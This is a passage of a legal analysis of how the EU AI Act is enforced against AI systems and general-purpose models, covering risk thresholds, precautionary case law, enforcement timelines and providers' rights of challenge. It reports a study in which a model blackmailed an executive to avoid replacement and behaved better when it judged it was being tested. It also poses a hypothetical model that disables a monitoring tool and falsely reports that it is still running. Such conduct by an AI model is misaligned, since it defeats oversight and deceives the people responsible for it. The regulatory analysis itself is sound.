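Article 79 takes its definition of risk from the Market Surveillance Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council*. Article 3(18) of that regulation defines risk as the combination of how likely a hazard is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be. The AI Act's own definition is almost the same and also applies to models.

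Under Article 3(19) of the Market Surveillance Regulation, a product "presents a risk" if it could harm a protected interest "to a degree which goes beyond that considered reasonable and acceptable" given its intended purpose and its normal or foreseeable use. The regulation protects many interests, including the environment and public security, but Article 79 of the AI Act counts only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

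How much error is acceptable depends on what the system is used for. An error rate that is harmless in a film recommender could be unacceptable in a tool that calculates insulin doses. A disclaimer does not remove foreseeable uses from the assessment. If users of a companion chatbot predictably ask it about medication, the authority can take those conversations into account even if the provider's terms forbid them.

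Under Article 3(20), a risk is **serious** if its probability and severity together require "rapid intervention by the market surveillance authorities". The authority must carry out a risk assessment first. The definition includes harm that takes time to appear, such as a chatbot's gradual effect on users with eating disorders.

Neither definition contains a number, and Article 3(20) leaves open whether to measure probability per use or across the whole market. The choice matters for software. Suppose a chatbot has five million conversations a day in the EU and gives a dangerous medical answer in one of every 100,000. The danger in any one conversation is tiny, but the chatbot gives about 50 dangerous answers a day. The Act is clearer for general-purpose models, because its definition of systemic risk refers to a model's reach.

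Under Article 19, an authority cannot treat a product's risk as serious just because a safer product exists or could be made. For example, a chatbot's risk would not be serious just because a rival gave a tenth as many dangerous answers. Without this rule, an authority could remove every product except the safest one.

The comparison can still show that a fix exists, which makes an order to correct the chatbot more reasonable. It is also directly relevant to the ban on nudification, because safeguards against such images must match the state of the art.

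### What do courts require when the science is uncertain?

EU courts have mostly dealt with uncertain science in cases about food, chemicals and medicines. They apply the precautionary principle, which lets authorities act against a risk before scientists have established that it is real.

#### Pfizer and Gowan

In 1998 the Council, which represents the member states, banned four antibiotics that farmers added to animal feed to speed up growth. It feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to people, though nobody had proved that this happened. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, one of the four antibiotics, challenged the ban in case T-13/99, arguing that the Council was trying to exclude all risk and had put politics before science.

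The Court of First Instance, now the General Court, upheld the ban in 2002. Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002) reproduces the court's press release. Under the ruling, an authority may not act on "mere conjecture" or aim for zero risk, but it does not have to wait until the danger is fully apparent. Before acting, it must assess the risk scientifically, as thoroughly as the urgency allows.

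The court was stricter about expert advice. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had found too little evidence for a ban. As Segnana explains in *The Precautionary Principle* (2002), an authority may depart from such an opinion, but its reasons must be at least as scientifically rigorous as the opinion. When Denmark later submitted a study on live rats, the committee replied only that it contained nothing new. The court did not accept this reply as a scientific opinion because it gave no reasons. It also did not accept the analysis of a standing committee that was not an independent scientific body and did not publish its work.

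The court decided a parallel case, Alpharma, on the same day. The Council had banned another of the antibiotics, bacitracin zinc, without asking the scientific committee about it specifically. The court accepted this because enough was already known about similar antibiotics.

Gowan (C-77/09), decided in 2010, concerned the pesticide fenarimol. The United Kingdom had assessed it for the EU and found its risks acceptable, and the Commission at first recommended approving it for ten years. After several member states raised concerns that fenarimol might disrupt hormones, the Commission approved it for only 18 months and for fewer uses. The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld these limits.

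Under the test in Gowan, an authority must identify the possible harm and assess it comprehensively, using the most reliable data available. If the results are insufficient, inconclusive or imprecise, but real harm remains likely should the risk materialise, the authority may restrict the product, provided its measures are objective and non-discriminatory. The Court did not consider the concerns about fenarimol purely hypothetical. Several studies supported them, and international guidelines for testing such effects were still unfinished.

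The Regulatory Review's *European Court of Justice Fails to Scrutinize Precautionary Principle* objects that the Court did not check whether the Commission had done its analysis properly. The criticism has some merit, because the Commission's own assessment had supported a longer approval. But the Commission restricted fenarimol instead of banning it, and the company could apply for renewal.

#### Limits in other cases

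The titanium dioxide case shows how a flawed study can undo a decision. The Commission had classified some powders of this white pigment as suspected of causing cancer when people inhale them. The General Court annulled the classification in 2022 because of a manifest error in assessing the reliability of a study, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union (2025). ALTIUS's *Titanium dioxide* traces the error to experts at the EU's chemicals agency, who had not properly considered the density of the particles. The Commission relied on their opinion and so made the same error.

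The Court of Justice upheld the annulment in August 2025. It found that the General Court had gone too far in its own review of the science, but agreed that the experts had overlooked relevant factors (eco-INSTITUT, 2025). The Commission therefore remains responsible for a bad evaluation even when it leaves the work to outside experts.

In 2002, the General Court annulled Commission decisions ordering medicines off the market, mainly because the Commission had no competence to make them. It added that the decisions would have failed even if the Commission had been competent. According to its *Judgment of the Court of First Instance in Joined Cases T-74/00*, authorities must reassess a medicine when "new data" raise doubts about its safety or efficacy. A model provider could cite this judgment if the Commission closed a case and later reopened it on the same evidence.

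The precautionary principle allows authorities to act but does not always require them to. In 2024 the General Court dismissed a claim by the environmental group PAN Europe that the Commission had to review its approval of an insecticide. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, a risk assessment involves deciding what level of risk is acceptable as well as evaluating the science. Campaigners would therefore find it hard to use the courts to force the Commission to withdraw a model.

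### Does this reasoning apply to models?

No court has yet decided whether the precautionary principle applies to Article 93, but there are good arguments that it does. In the PAN Europe case, the General Court described the principle as covering potential risks to public health, security and the environment, which clearly include biological attacks and large-scale hacking. The word "concern" in Article 93(1)(b) also suggests that the legislators did not expect certainty. Companies that signed the safety chapter of the Code of Practice have recognised the principle's role where science cannot yet fully assess a systemic risk.

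A provider would reply that these cases come from a different kind of law. A pesticide needs approval before anyone can sell it, and in Gowan the company had to show that fenarimol met the safety criteria. A general-purpose model needs no approval, so the Commission has to make the case against it. The legislators also set a specific threshold in Article 93(1)(b), which the Commission should not be able to lower by appealing to a general principle.

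The evidence required should probably depend on the reason for the request. If the Commission wants to reduce a systemic risk, the precautionary cases are a sensible guide to what "substantiated" means. If it accuses the provider of a breach, it should have to prove the breach. Scientists may disagree about whether a model could help someone build a weapon, but whether its provider published a summary of the training data is a question of fact.

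Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a provider that ignored a plausible danger could be in breach even if the danger later turned out to be small. The Commission would have to prove that the provider had failed to assess the danger, but not that the danger was real.

If courts apply Pfizer, the Commission should consult the scientific panel before it requests a withdrawal, even though Article 93 does not require this. The Board could not take the panel's place, because it is not an independent scientific body. The Commission would need a reasoned opinion from the panel rather than a brief remark, or an equally good scientific basis of its own.

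The Commission could also cite Pfizer against a provider that refused access to its model. The assessment only has to be as thorough as circumstances allow, so the Commission could use public research and the provider's own documents. This supports the view that it can sometimes request a withdrawal without a full evaluation.

### What can each kind of evidence prove?

National authorities may use "any information, document, finding, statement, or any intelligence" as evidence under Article 14(5) of the Market Surveillance Regulation. This could include a leaked email or a journalist's screenshots. The AI Act does not expressly extend this rule to the AI Office or to cases about models. That should make little difference, because EU courts already let the Commission use any reliable evidence in competition cases. Deciding how much weight to give each kind of evidence is harder than deciding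 whether it can be used.

**Provider documents** are the best evidence of what a company knew and when. A company can hardly dispute its own test results. But the company chooses which tests to run and how to describe them, and the threat of a fine for misleading answers does not make it run tests it would rather avoid. If a provider submits a certificate from an accredited testing body, a national authority must take "due account" of it, but can still reach a different conclusion.

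**Incident reports** show what happened outside the laboratory. From December 2027, providers of high-risk systems must report a serious incident as soon as they establish a reasonable likelihood that the system caused it. Until they inform the authorities, they must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation. A system with few reports may still be unsafe, because people may never notice that it misled them.

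**Whistleblowers** can reveal tests that a company left out of its documents. Article 87 extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act, but those protections may not help an engineer in San Francisco whose employer sues under American law. One credible account could justify an investigation and help officials identify which files to request. It would rarely be enough to justify a withdrawal, because the authority must state the exact grounds for its order and give the company a chance to respond.

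Outside evaluators are more independent than the provider, but they often have limited access and may depend on developers' goodwill to keep it. An authority's own evaluation should carry the most weight, at least for models, because the Commission can examine the model's internals and choose the tests itself.

#### How well do tests predict behaviour in use?

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, which is a weakness of every evaluation. Anthropic examined this in its 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, which placed Claude Opus 4 in a simulated company as an email assistant. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. In one version, the researchers asked the model to first consider whether the situation was a test.

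The model blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of the runs where it stated that it was in a test. This does not prove that recognising the test caused the better behaviour, since something else in a run could have influenced both. The scenario was also contrived, and Anthropic had seen no such blackmail in real use. A test can therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

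The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large group of independent experts, found that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use. This makes pre-release testing less reliable.

A test that finds dangerous behaviour is strong evidence that a model can behave that way under the test's conditions, but it does not establish how often the model does so in use. A test that finds none is weak evidence that the model is safe. The Commission would need to record the version of the model, the instructions and tools it had, the safeguards in place, how many times the test was run and how the results were scored. It should also check for signs that the model recognised the test. If the Commission ignored such signs, a provider could compare the omission to the failure to account for particle density in the titanium dioxide case.

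### A model that deceives its testers

Suppose a widely used chatbot runs on its developer's own model, which has systemic risk. Outside researchers give the model 1,000 programming tasks designed to elicit cheating. In 30 of them, the model switches off a monitoring tool, then reports that the tool is still running. Nobody knows of any harm in real use.

| Possible step | Is the threshold met? | Reason |
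|---|---|---|
| Request for information (91) | Yes | The Commission needs the information to check that the developer assessed this risk |
| Qualified alert (90) | Probably | The behaviour is specific, but the panel must explain how it could cause harm across the EU |
| Evaluation of the model (92) | Yes | The model has systemic risk, and the AI Office wants to investigate that risk |
| Request to reduce the risk (93(1)(b)) | Arguable, and only after an evaluation | The concern is serious but comes from artificial tasks |
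| Request for withdrawal (93(1)(c)) | Probably not | Nobody has shown that milder measures would fail |
| Interim measures | Not yet | They require a prima facie breach by the developer |
| Investigation of the chatbot (75a) | Probably not | The tests do not suggest that the chatbot breaks a rule on AI systems |

Article 92, in the European Commission's online text, sets no level of suspicion that the AI Office must reach before it evaluates a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks. The threshold for interim measures is higher. The Commission's implementing regulation requires signs of an infringement, and a model's dishonesty is not in itself an infringement by its developer. It would be an infringement if the developer had known about the dishonesty and left it out of its risk assessment.

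The Act's ban on AI systems that use deceptive techniques is unlikely to help. Article 5(1)(a) covers deception that materially distorts people's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A false report to researchers in a controlled test does not obviously do either.

A national authority would have even less usable evidence. If an airline's rebooking assistant ran on the same model, the authority would need sufficient reason to think that the assistant itself endangered health, safety or fundamental rights, and an assistant that can only change flights has no monitoring tool to switch off.

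Under the precautionary cases, the danger is more than conjecture because researchers have observed the behaviour. Their results resemble those of the Danish rat study in Pfizer, which supported one link in the chain from farm animals to patients but did not show that any patient had been harmed. The Commission would still need several kinds of evidence before it could request more than information.

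The AI Office would need to know how often the model deceives people in real use. The 3% rate from the tests does not measure this, because the researchers chose tasks that invited cheating. The AI Office could ask the developer to check a random sample of real tasks. If 1,000 tasks contained no deception, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. (With no failures in *n* independent trials, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by *n*.) For a model that performs a million such tasks a day, that could mean up to 3,000 deceptions daily. To bring the limit down to one in a million, reviewers would have to find no deception in about three million tasks. The result would mean little unless they could reliably recognise deception.

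The Commission would also need to know why the model gave false reports. It may have concealed what it did, or it may have lost track of which tools were running. Both are faults, but a model that hides its actions is more likely to defeat its safeguards. To distinguish these explanations, evaluators could vary the model's incentive to lie and examine its internal state when it answers.

How severe the harm could be depends on what the model controls. A false report about a student's homework matters much less than one about security software in a hospital. Evaluators would have to test the model in realistic versions of its riskiest uses.

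Finally, the Commission would need evidence about remedies. If a monitor that the model cannot switch off catches every attempt, a request to add one would be much easier to justify than a withdrawal. If the model finds ways around that monitor, or the developer refuses to install it, the case for withdrawal becomes much stronger. While the tests continue, the Commission might ask the developer to keep the model away from security software for a few months. Such a limit would be easier to defend because it is narrow and temporary, like the 18-month approval in Gowan.

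## How fast can an AI system or model be removed?

If a national authority evaluates an AI system in four weeks and the company then refuses to cooperate, the authority can ban the system from its national market about nine weeks after starting. In an emergency it could do so within days. Removing a general-purpose model would probably take much longer, because the Commission has almost no deadlines and, if a provider refuses a request, can only fine it. The Commission has also given itself a power to block models urgently, but a court might not uphold that power.

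### Three cases that start on the same day

Suppose three cases start on Monday 4 January 2027:

- A companion chatbot, built on another company's model, puts teenagers' health at risk and does not tell them that they are talking to a machine.
- A hiring tool reads applicants' emotions, which the Act prohibits.
- The AI Office suspects that a model with systemic risk can help people attack power grids, and that its developer never assessed this risk.

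National authorities handle the first two cases. The Act sets no time limit for their evaluations, so the dates below assume four weeks. They also assume that both companies refuse to change anything and that the authorities never delay. They do not account for public holidays. The time limits come from the amended Act, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, and from the Market Surveillance Regulation.

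| Step | Time limit | Chatbot | Hiring tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation starts | None | 4 January | 4 January |
| Evaluation ends | None | 1 February | 1 February |
| Company's time to comment ends | At least 10 working days | 15 February | 15 February |
| Authority orders correction | "Without undue delay" | 16 February | 16 February |
| Company's time to correct ends | At most 15 working days | 9 March | 9 March |
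| Authority bans the system and notifies the Commission and other countries | Notification "without undue delay" | 10 March | 10 March |
| Time for objections ends | 3 months, or 30 days for a prohibited practice | 10 June | 9 April |
| Commission rules on any objection | 6 months from notification, or 60 days for a prohibited practice | 10 September | 10 May |

Both bans come on 10 March, even though the hiring tool is illegal outright. The Act speeds up a prohibited-practice case only after the first ban, by giving other authorities and the Commission less time to react. However, the authority could give the hiring company just two days to switch off the emotion score, because 15 working days is a maximum.

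Each March ban applies in only one country. If nobody objects, authorities elsewhere must restrict the hiring tool after 9 April and the chatbot after 10 June, without undue delay but with no fixed deadline. If someone objects and the Commission upholds the bans, those dates could move to May for the hiring tool and September for the chatbot.

The authority may have to hear the company twice, because Article 18 of the Market Surveillance Regulation covers every "measure, decision or order". The dates are based on the authority asking for comments on a possible ban when it orders the correction. If it asks only after the company has missed the deadline, the ban moves to 25 March.

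The evaluation could cause a much longer delay. Proving that a chatbot damages teenagers' health may take many months, while an inspector can check in minutes whether it identifies itself as a machine. If the evaluation took six months, the ban would be delayed until August.

If the chatbot ran on its provider's own model, the AI Office would handle the case, so none of these deadlines for correction, objections or rulings would apply. A national authority that asked the Office on 4 January to take the case might not learn until 4 May whether it would.

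#### The model case

No stage of the third case has a fixed end date. The dates below assume four weeks for each step whose length the law doesn't specify.

| Step | Time limit | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Commission requests information | None | 4 January |
| Provider replies | Set by the Commission | 1 February |
| AI Office has consulted the Board and has access to the model | Set by the Commission for access; none for consultation | 1 March |
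| Evaluation ends | None | 29 March |
| Provider's time to comment on a withdrawal ends | At least 10 working days | 12 April |
| Commission requests withdrawal | None | 13 April |
| Provider's time to withdraw the model ends | Set by the Commission | 11 May |
| Commission sends preliminary findings for a fine | None | 8 June |
| Provider's time to reply ends | At least 21 days | 29 June |
| Commission imposes a fine | None, apart from the limitation period | 27 July |

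The two fixed periods are minimums that protect the provider. The ten working days come from Article 94, which gives model providers the same right to be heard that other companies have under Article 18. The 21-day period was 14 days in the March 2026 draft, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026).

If the provider refused to withdraw the model, it would owe a fine almost seven months after the first request, and the model could still be on sale. Structured dialogues before the requests for information, access and withdrawal could add time. A qualified alert would give the AI Office a two-week deadline, but the Office could meet it by sending a request for information.

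The Commission could request a withdrawal sooner, on 16 February, if Article 93 allows it to do so without an evaluation. It could make the request even earlier if it already had enough evidence and did not need to ask for information.

Experience so far suggests that four weeks per step is optimistic. More than three months after the August requests that Mätzler describes, the Commission had not started an evaluation. But those requests were the first under a new law and mostly about general practices, so they are weak evidence of how fast the Commission would move in an emergency.

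### Urgent action against AI systems

Under Article 18(3) of the Market Surveillance Regulation, an authority can act before hearing the company if a danger to health, safety or another public interest protected by the relevant law is too urgent to wait. The authority must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review its decision.

Skipping the hearing would bring the chatbot's ban forward by two weeks. The authority would still have to evaluate the system and give the company a chance to correct it, but Article 79 sets no minimum time for either step. If an app advertised that it undresses people in photographs without their consent, an authority could confirm the breach on Monday 4 January, order the provider to withdraw the app by Tuesday evening, and ban it on Wednesday.

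Article 19 offers a more direct route for products that present a serious risk, because the authority can ban, withdraw or recall them without ordering a correction first. The authority must carry out a risk assessment, but the regulation sets no minimum length for it.

The AI Act's rules on serious incidents refer to Article 19 of the Market Surveillance Regulation, so the legislators evidently expected authorities to use that article against AI systems, although a provider could object that Article 79 of the Act sets a specific procedure for AI and that the Regulation gives way to more specific rules with the same objective. The authority's case would be strongest if waiting for a correction would expose people to grave harm.

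Under Article 20, an authority that takes or intends to take a measure against a serious risk must immediately notify the Commission if the risk or the measure has effects across a border. It does this through Safety Gate (formerly RAPEX), the EU's rapid alert system for dangerous products. It must also report any voluntary steps the company has told it about, such as a withdrawal. An alert can warn authorities across the EU long before the objection period ends, but each must still take its own measures.

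#### The seven-day deadline after an incident

Article 73(8) of the AI Act sets the shortest deadline for any authority. National authorities and the AI Office have seven days from receiving a provider's report of a serious incident to take "appropriate measures" under Article 19 of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020. They do not have to remove the system if the risk turns out not to be serious or if a smaller step would eliminate it.

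The provider first has time to report the incident, usually 15 days but only two after a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. If a provider learned on 3 January 2028 that its high-risk system had probably caused a death, it would have 10 days to report, until 13 January, and the authority would have to act by 20 January. A provider that did not notice the death, or did not connect it to the system, might report much later.

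The deadline has no practical effect until the high-risk rules apply, because only providers of high-risk systems have to report. Even then, it will not cover deaths involving AI medical devices. Under the AI Act, providers of these devices need to report only breaches of fundamental rights, because medical device law has its own rules for reporting injuries and deaths.

No equivalent exists for general-purpose models, because the Act does not require the Commission to respond to an incident report by any date.

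### Can the Commission block a model urgently?

The draft rules of March 2026 allowed the Commission to order interim measures against a model, and the power survived in the final version. Under Article 5(3) of the European Commission's implementing regulation, the measures may include preventing a model "from being made available on the market". The Commission must meet three conditions:

- It acts by decision, before it opens proceedings for a fine.
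- The matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects.
- It has made a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to a breach on first examination.

In the power-grid case, the Commission might meet these conditions in January. It could ask for the developer's risk assessment and give the developer a day or two to answer. If the developer had none, that would be a simple breach, and the Commission would not need to finish testing the model first. A dangerous model whose developer had followed every rule would be harder to block, because danger alone is not enough.

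Article 5(3) does not use the words "withdraw" or "recall". But for a model that runs on its developer's servers, an order to stop making it available would have much the same effect as a withdrawal, because the developer supplies the model continuously. For an open-weight model, the order could stop new downloads from the developer but would not remove copies that people already have. The list of measures is not exhaustive, so the Commission might also try to order a recall, but such a severe measure would be easier to challenge because the text does not name it.

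Read literally, the timing condition means that the Commission loses the power to order interim measures as soon as it opens proceedings, even if the danger becomes urgent during the case. The Commission could argue that "before opening proceedings" means "even before opening proceedings". The AI Act also sets no maximum duration for interim measures, whereas the Digital Services Act requires the Commission to set a renewable period for them.

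#### A weak legal basis

The implementing regulation relies on Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the AI Act, which let the Commission write detailed rules for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine. Neither these articles nor the Act's other articles on enforcement against models mention interim measures. A provider would argue that the Commission has used procedural rules to give itself a power that the legislators did not grant.

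The Commission's best precedent for ordering interim measures is *Camera Care*, a 1980 competition case. The Court of Justice held that the Commission could order such measures even though the competition regulation of the time did not mention them, because otherwise its final decisions might come too late to have any effect. The same reasoning seems to apply well to a dangerous model.

But in *Ford* (1984), the Court annulled an interim order because the Commission could not have imposed the same measure in its final decision. This is a problem for Article 5(3), because the Commission cannot itself ban a model at the end of a case. An interim ban would be stronger than anything the Commission could do later, unless a court treated a request under Article 93 as a binding order to withdraw.

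It is also unclear what would happen if a provider ignored an interim measure, because Article 101 does not list this among the grounds for a fine. The Commission would therefore be wise to request a restriction under Article 93(1)(c) at the same time. It could use the urgency exception in Article 18(3) to skip the ten-day hearing, and could fine the provider for ignoring the request even if a court later struck down Article 5(3).

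### How fast have authorities acted under other laws?

European authorities have restricted well-known digital services within days, under data protection law and the Digital Services Act.

| Case | Starting point | Restriction | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | Data leak on 20 March 2023 | Order on 30 March 2023 | 10 days |
| DeepSeek in Italy | Regulator's questions on 28 January 2025 | Order on 30 January 2025 | 2 days |
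| TikTok Lite's rewards in the EU | Commission's questions on 17 April 2024 | Company suspended them on 24 April 2024 | 7 days |

Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data after a leak exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy the next day. The authority acted quickly because its president could sign an urgent order alone, and did so without hearing OpenAI first. It also didn't have to test how the model behaved, because its main objections were to problems visible from outside the company: OpenAI did not properly inform people about its use of their data, had no clear legal basis for training on it, and did not check users' ages.

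In April the authority set conditions for lifting the order, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April. The authority did not announce the final decision from its full investigation until December 2024.

OpenAI had no establishment in the EU in March 2023, so Italy's data protection authority did not have to leave the ChatGPT case to a lead regulator in another country. An Italian market surveillance authority could not issue a similar order under the AI Act, because the AI Office supervises ChatGPT, but the data protection authority keeps its own powers.

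The same authority asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek what data it collected and where it stored them, and gave it 20 days to answer. DeepSeek's companies replied almost at once that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The authority considered this wholly inadequate and ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. The case was fast because the reply left little to investigate. The app had disappeared from Italian app stores before the order.

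**TikTok Lite** let users in France and Spain earn points by watching and liking videos, and exchange the points for rewards such as vouchers. The Commission feared the scheme was addictive, especially for children. On 17 April 2024 it gave TikTok 24 hours to provide a risk assessment, which the Digital Services Act requires before a very large platform launches such a feature. On 22 April it opened proceedings and announced it intended to suspend the scheme. TikTok suspended it two days later, before the Commission issued an order. On 5 August the Commission made binding TikTok's promise to withdraw the scheme permanently from the EU.

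The case took 105 days from opening to binding commitments, but this delay mattered little because the scheme had already stopped. The Commission moved quickly at the start because the law gave it explicit interim powers and because it is easy to prove that a document is missing.

The TikTok case is the best comparison for a general-purpose model. The Commission was the enforcer, and a developer that releases a model without assessing its systemic risks commits a breach similar to TikTok's. But TikTok gave up one feature, which it had just launched in two countries. A developer that withdrew its main model from the EU would lose far more, so it would have a stronger reason to resist.

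### Does anyone have the staff to act quickly?

The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people when the Commission's powers over models began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. In an earlier parliamentary reply, Virkkunen said this unit, the AI safety unit, had over 40 staff, mostly with technical backgrounds, and the whole AI Office had more than 140 (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The two figures for the unit may count temporary staff differently.

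Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the AI Office's safety unit and its regulation and compliance unit have 71 staff combined. More than 30 companies received information requests in the first round, so the two units had about two people per company, and the Office also has to supervise chatbots and the AI in very large platforms. Fortune (2026) reports that the Office is adding 38 people. But Politis expects about 40 new posts to open during 2027, so many of the new staff would arrive too late for a case that began in January 2027.

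The AI Office was also slow to fill its senior technical posts. It had no head of AI safety from June 2024 until December 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). At that point it still had no lead scientific adviser to guide the testing and evaluation of models. Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford, took that post at the start of enforcement (University of Oxford, *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*), so he had little time to prepare methods for the first evaluations. Outside experts could help, but only after the Office had vetted them.

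An authority also needs to learn about a danger early. The AI Office has opened separate reporting channels for the public, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post (quoted in 高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Even if OpenAI told the Commission first, as a news report said, the Commission still depended on the company to come forward.

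#### National authorities

In some countries, the national timelines could not start on 4 January. According to a European Parliament briefing, still only eight member states had a notified contact point in March 2026, seven months after the deadline. Germany, France and Portugal were not on the European Commission's list.

This figure is an imperfect measure of readiness, because a country can have a working authority without having notified a contact point, and one that has notified a contact point may have few inspectors. Denmark is partly ready. Its digital agency has inspected companies for prohibited practices, but B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported on 6 August that the country had not yet designated its national supervisor and had no route for complaints. The agency's mandate probably did not yet cover the transparency rules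 that had started to apply on 2 August.

The Commission can bring infringement proceedings against a member state that fails to appoint an authority, but these usually take years. People in a country without a working authority may do better to complain about a dangerous app in another country where it is on sale. The authority there could ban the app on its own market and alert the rest of the EU, but the app would stay available in the first country until its government appointed someone who could remove it.

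## How can a provider contest an order?

A provider can argue its case to the authority before the decision and go to court afterwards. National courts hear challenges to national orders, and the EU's General Court hears challenges to decisions of the Commission, including its AI Office. An order usually stays in force during the court case, which can take years. A provider can probably also challenge a request to withdraw a general-purpose model, but no court has ruled on this yet.

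### Rights before the decision

Article 18 of the Market Surveillance Regulation sets out a company's minimum rights. The company normally has at least 10 working days to comment, and the decision must state its exact grounds and explain how to appeal and by when. The AI Act extends these rights to companies in the AI Office's cases about AI systems (Article 75d) and to providers of general-purpose models (Article 94).

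A company's reply to an authority's findings can change the outcome. The EU Product Compliance Network's *Good Practice for Market Surveillance* (2025), a non-binding guide, tells national authorities to review their findings on compliance and risk in light of the reply. They can close the case if the company then corrects the fault voluntarily and in full. The guide also warns that a reply can lead authorities to assess the case as more serious. For example, a provider that blames a fault on a recent update may reveal that the same update affected its other products.

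A company that corrects its system only after a ban is in a weaker position than it would have been under the EU's 2008 rules, which required authorities to promptly withdraw or amend a measure once the company showed that it had taken effective action. The 2019 regulation deleted the chapter containing this rule (*Community Market Surveillance Framework and Controls of Products Entering the Community Market*), and the correlation table in the EU's consolidated text lists no successor to the rule. The company can still argue that banning a corrected system is disproportionate, and can normally ask a national court to review a refusal to lift the ban.

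#### Access to the file

In a case about an AI system, the provider can see the AI Office's file before the final decision. The file may contain evidence in the provider's favour, such as tests in which its chatbot behaved safely. Under Article 75d (in Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act), the provider and the Office negotiate the terms of access, and the Office sets them if they cannot agree. The provider cannot see the Office's internal documents or its correspondence with national authorities.

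The European Commission's 2026 implementing regulation has more detailed rules for cases that may end in a fine on a model provider. The provider can see the file only after it receives the preliminary findings. It then gets every document the findings mention, with business secrets redacted. Normally, only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the provider has named in advance can read the full documents, and they may not share the contents with the provider. These advisers have one week to ask the Commission to give the provider a redacted version of a further document.

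A provider cannot see the scientific panel's internal documents, so it might never find out if the panel's members disagreed about a model's risks before they issued an alert.

The provider's written reply to the preliminary findings can be up to 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence. The Commission may ignore anything that arrives late, but can extend the deadline if the provider asks in time and gives good reasons.

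These rules do not cover requests to withdraw a model, so a provider that receives such a request would have to rely on Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which gives everyone access to their own file.

| | National order against a system | AI Office decision against a system | Request to withdraw a model | Fine on a model provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum time to comment | 10 working days | 10 working days | 10 working days | 21 days |
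| Preliminary findings | Not required by the Act | Yes | Not required by the Act | Yes |
| Access to the file | Depends on national law | Yes, on negotiated terms | No specific rule | Yes, after the preliminary findings |

A company that is refused access to documents usually has to wait for the final decision before it can challenge the refusal in court. In a 1992 competition case (available on BAILII), cement producers tried to challenge such a refusal immediately. The court held that the refusal was only a preparatory step, which the companies could contest when challenging the final decision. Even then, a court normally annuls the final decision only if the company could have defended itself better with the missing documents.

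However, a company can immediately challenge a Commission decision to show its secrets to someone else, because a court cannot undo the disclosure. The Court of Justice allowed such a challenge in *AKZO Chemie* (1986). The 2026 implementing regulation requires at least a week between the decision and the disclosure, so that the owner of the information has time to go to court.

### Which court hears the case?

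#### National orders

A provider challenges a national order in the courts of the country that issued it, under that country's rules and deadlines. If several countries ban the same system, the provider may have to sue in each.

Suppose the Portuguese authority bans the Lisbon company's emotion-reading hiring tool, and the company argues in a Portuguese court that job applicants are not yet in the "workplace". The court could decide that question itself or refer it to the Court of Justice, which would say what "workplace" means. The Portuguese court would then decide whether the ban was lawful.

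A court whose judgments nobody can appeal must normally refer such a question if the answer is unclear. The reference typically adds more than a year to the case, but the answer guides courts across the EU. CVCE, an online archive on European integration, explains that national courts can also refer questions about whether an EU act is valid. They cannot declare an EU act invalid themselves.

#### Decisions of the Commission and the AI Office

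Companies, including those from outside the EU, can challenge these decisions in the General Court under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). They have two months from receiving the decision, plus ten days that the court's rules add for distance. The losing side can appeal to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law.

Articles 75c and 101 of the AI Act give the EU courts "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, so the General Court can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. It cannot rewrite an order. If the Commission orders the withdrawal of a chatbot when an age check would have been enough, the court can annul the order but cannot impose the age check instead. The Commission could then adopt a new, better-reasoned order.

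The court decides legal questions for itself, such as whether the Act covers a model that is still being tested. When it reviews the Commission's complex technical judgments, it looks for manifest errors and does not substitute its own assessment. Judges must still check the evidence. In *Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice said they must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, includes all the relevant information, and can support the conclusions.

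A provider is more likely to overturn an order by showing that evaluators tested the wrong version of its model than by arguing that they overestimated the risk. Its best arguments may be purely legal, because courts have not yet interpreted much of the Act.

### Can a provider challenge a request to withdraw a model?

Article 93 lets the Commission "request" the withdrawal of a general-purpose model, and a provider that does not comply can be fined. A company can challenge only acts with binding legal effects. *Judgment of the Court, IBM/Commission, Case 60/81* (1981) set this test, which requires an act to affect the company's interests by "bringing about a distinct change in" its legal position. IBM had asked the Court of Justice to annul the letter in which the Commission opened a competition case and set out its objections. The Court refused to hear the challenge because the letter was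 only a step towards a final decision, which IBM could challenge later.

Most acts under the AI Act are easy to classify:

| Act | Can the company challenge it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office's simple request for information about a system | No | The company does not have to answer |
| AI Office's decision requiring information | Yes | The Act says that the EU courts can review it |
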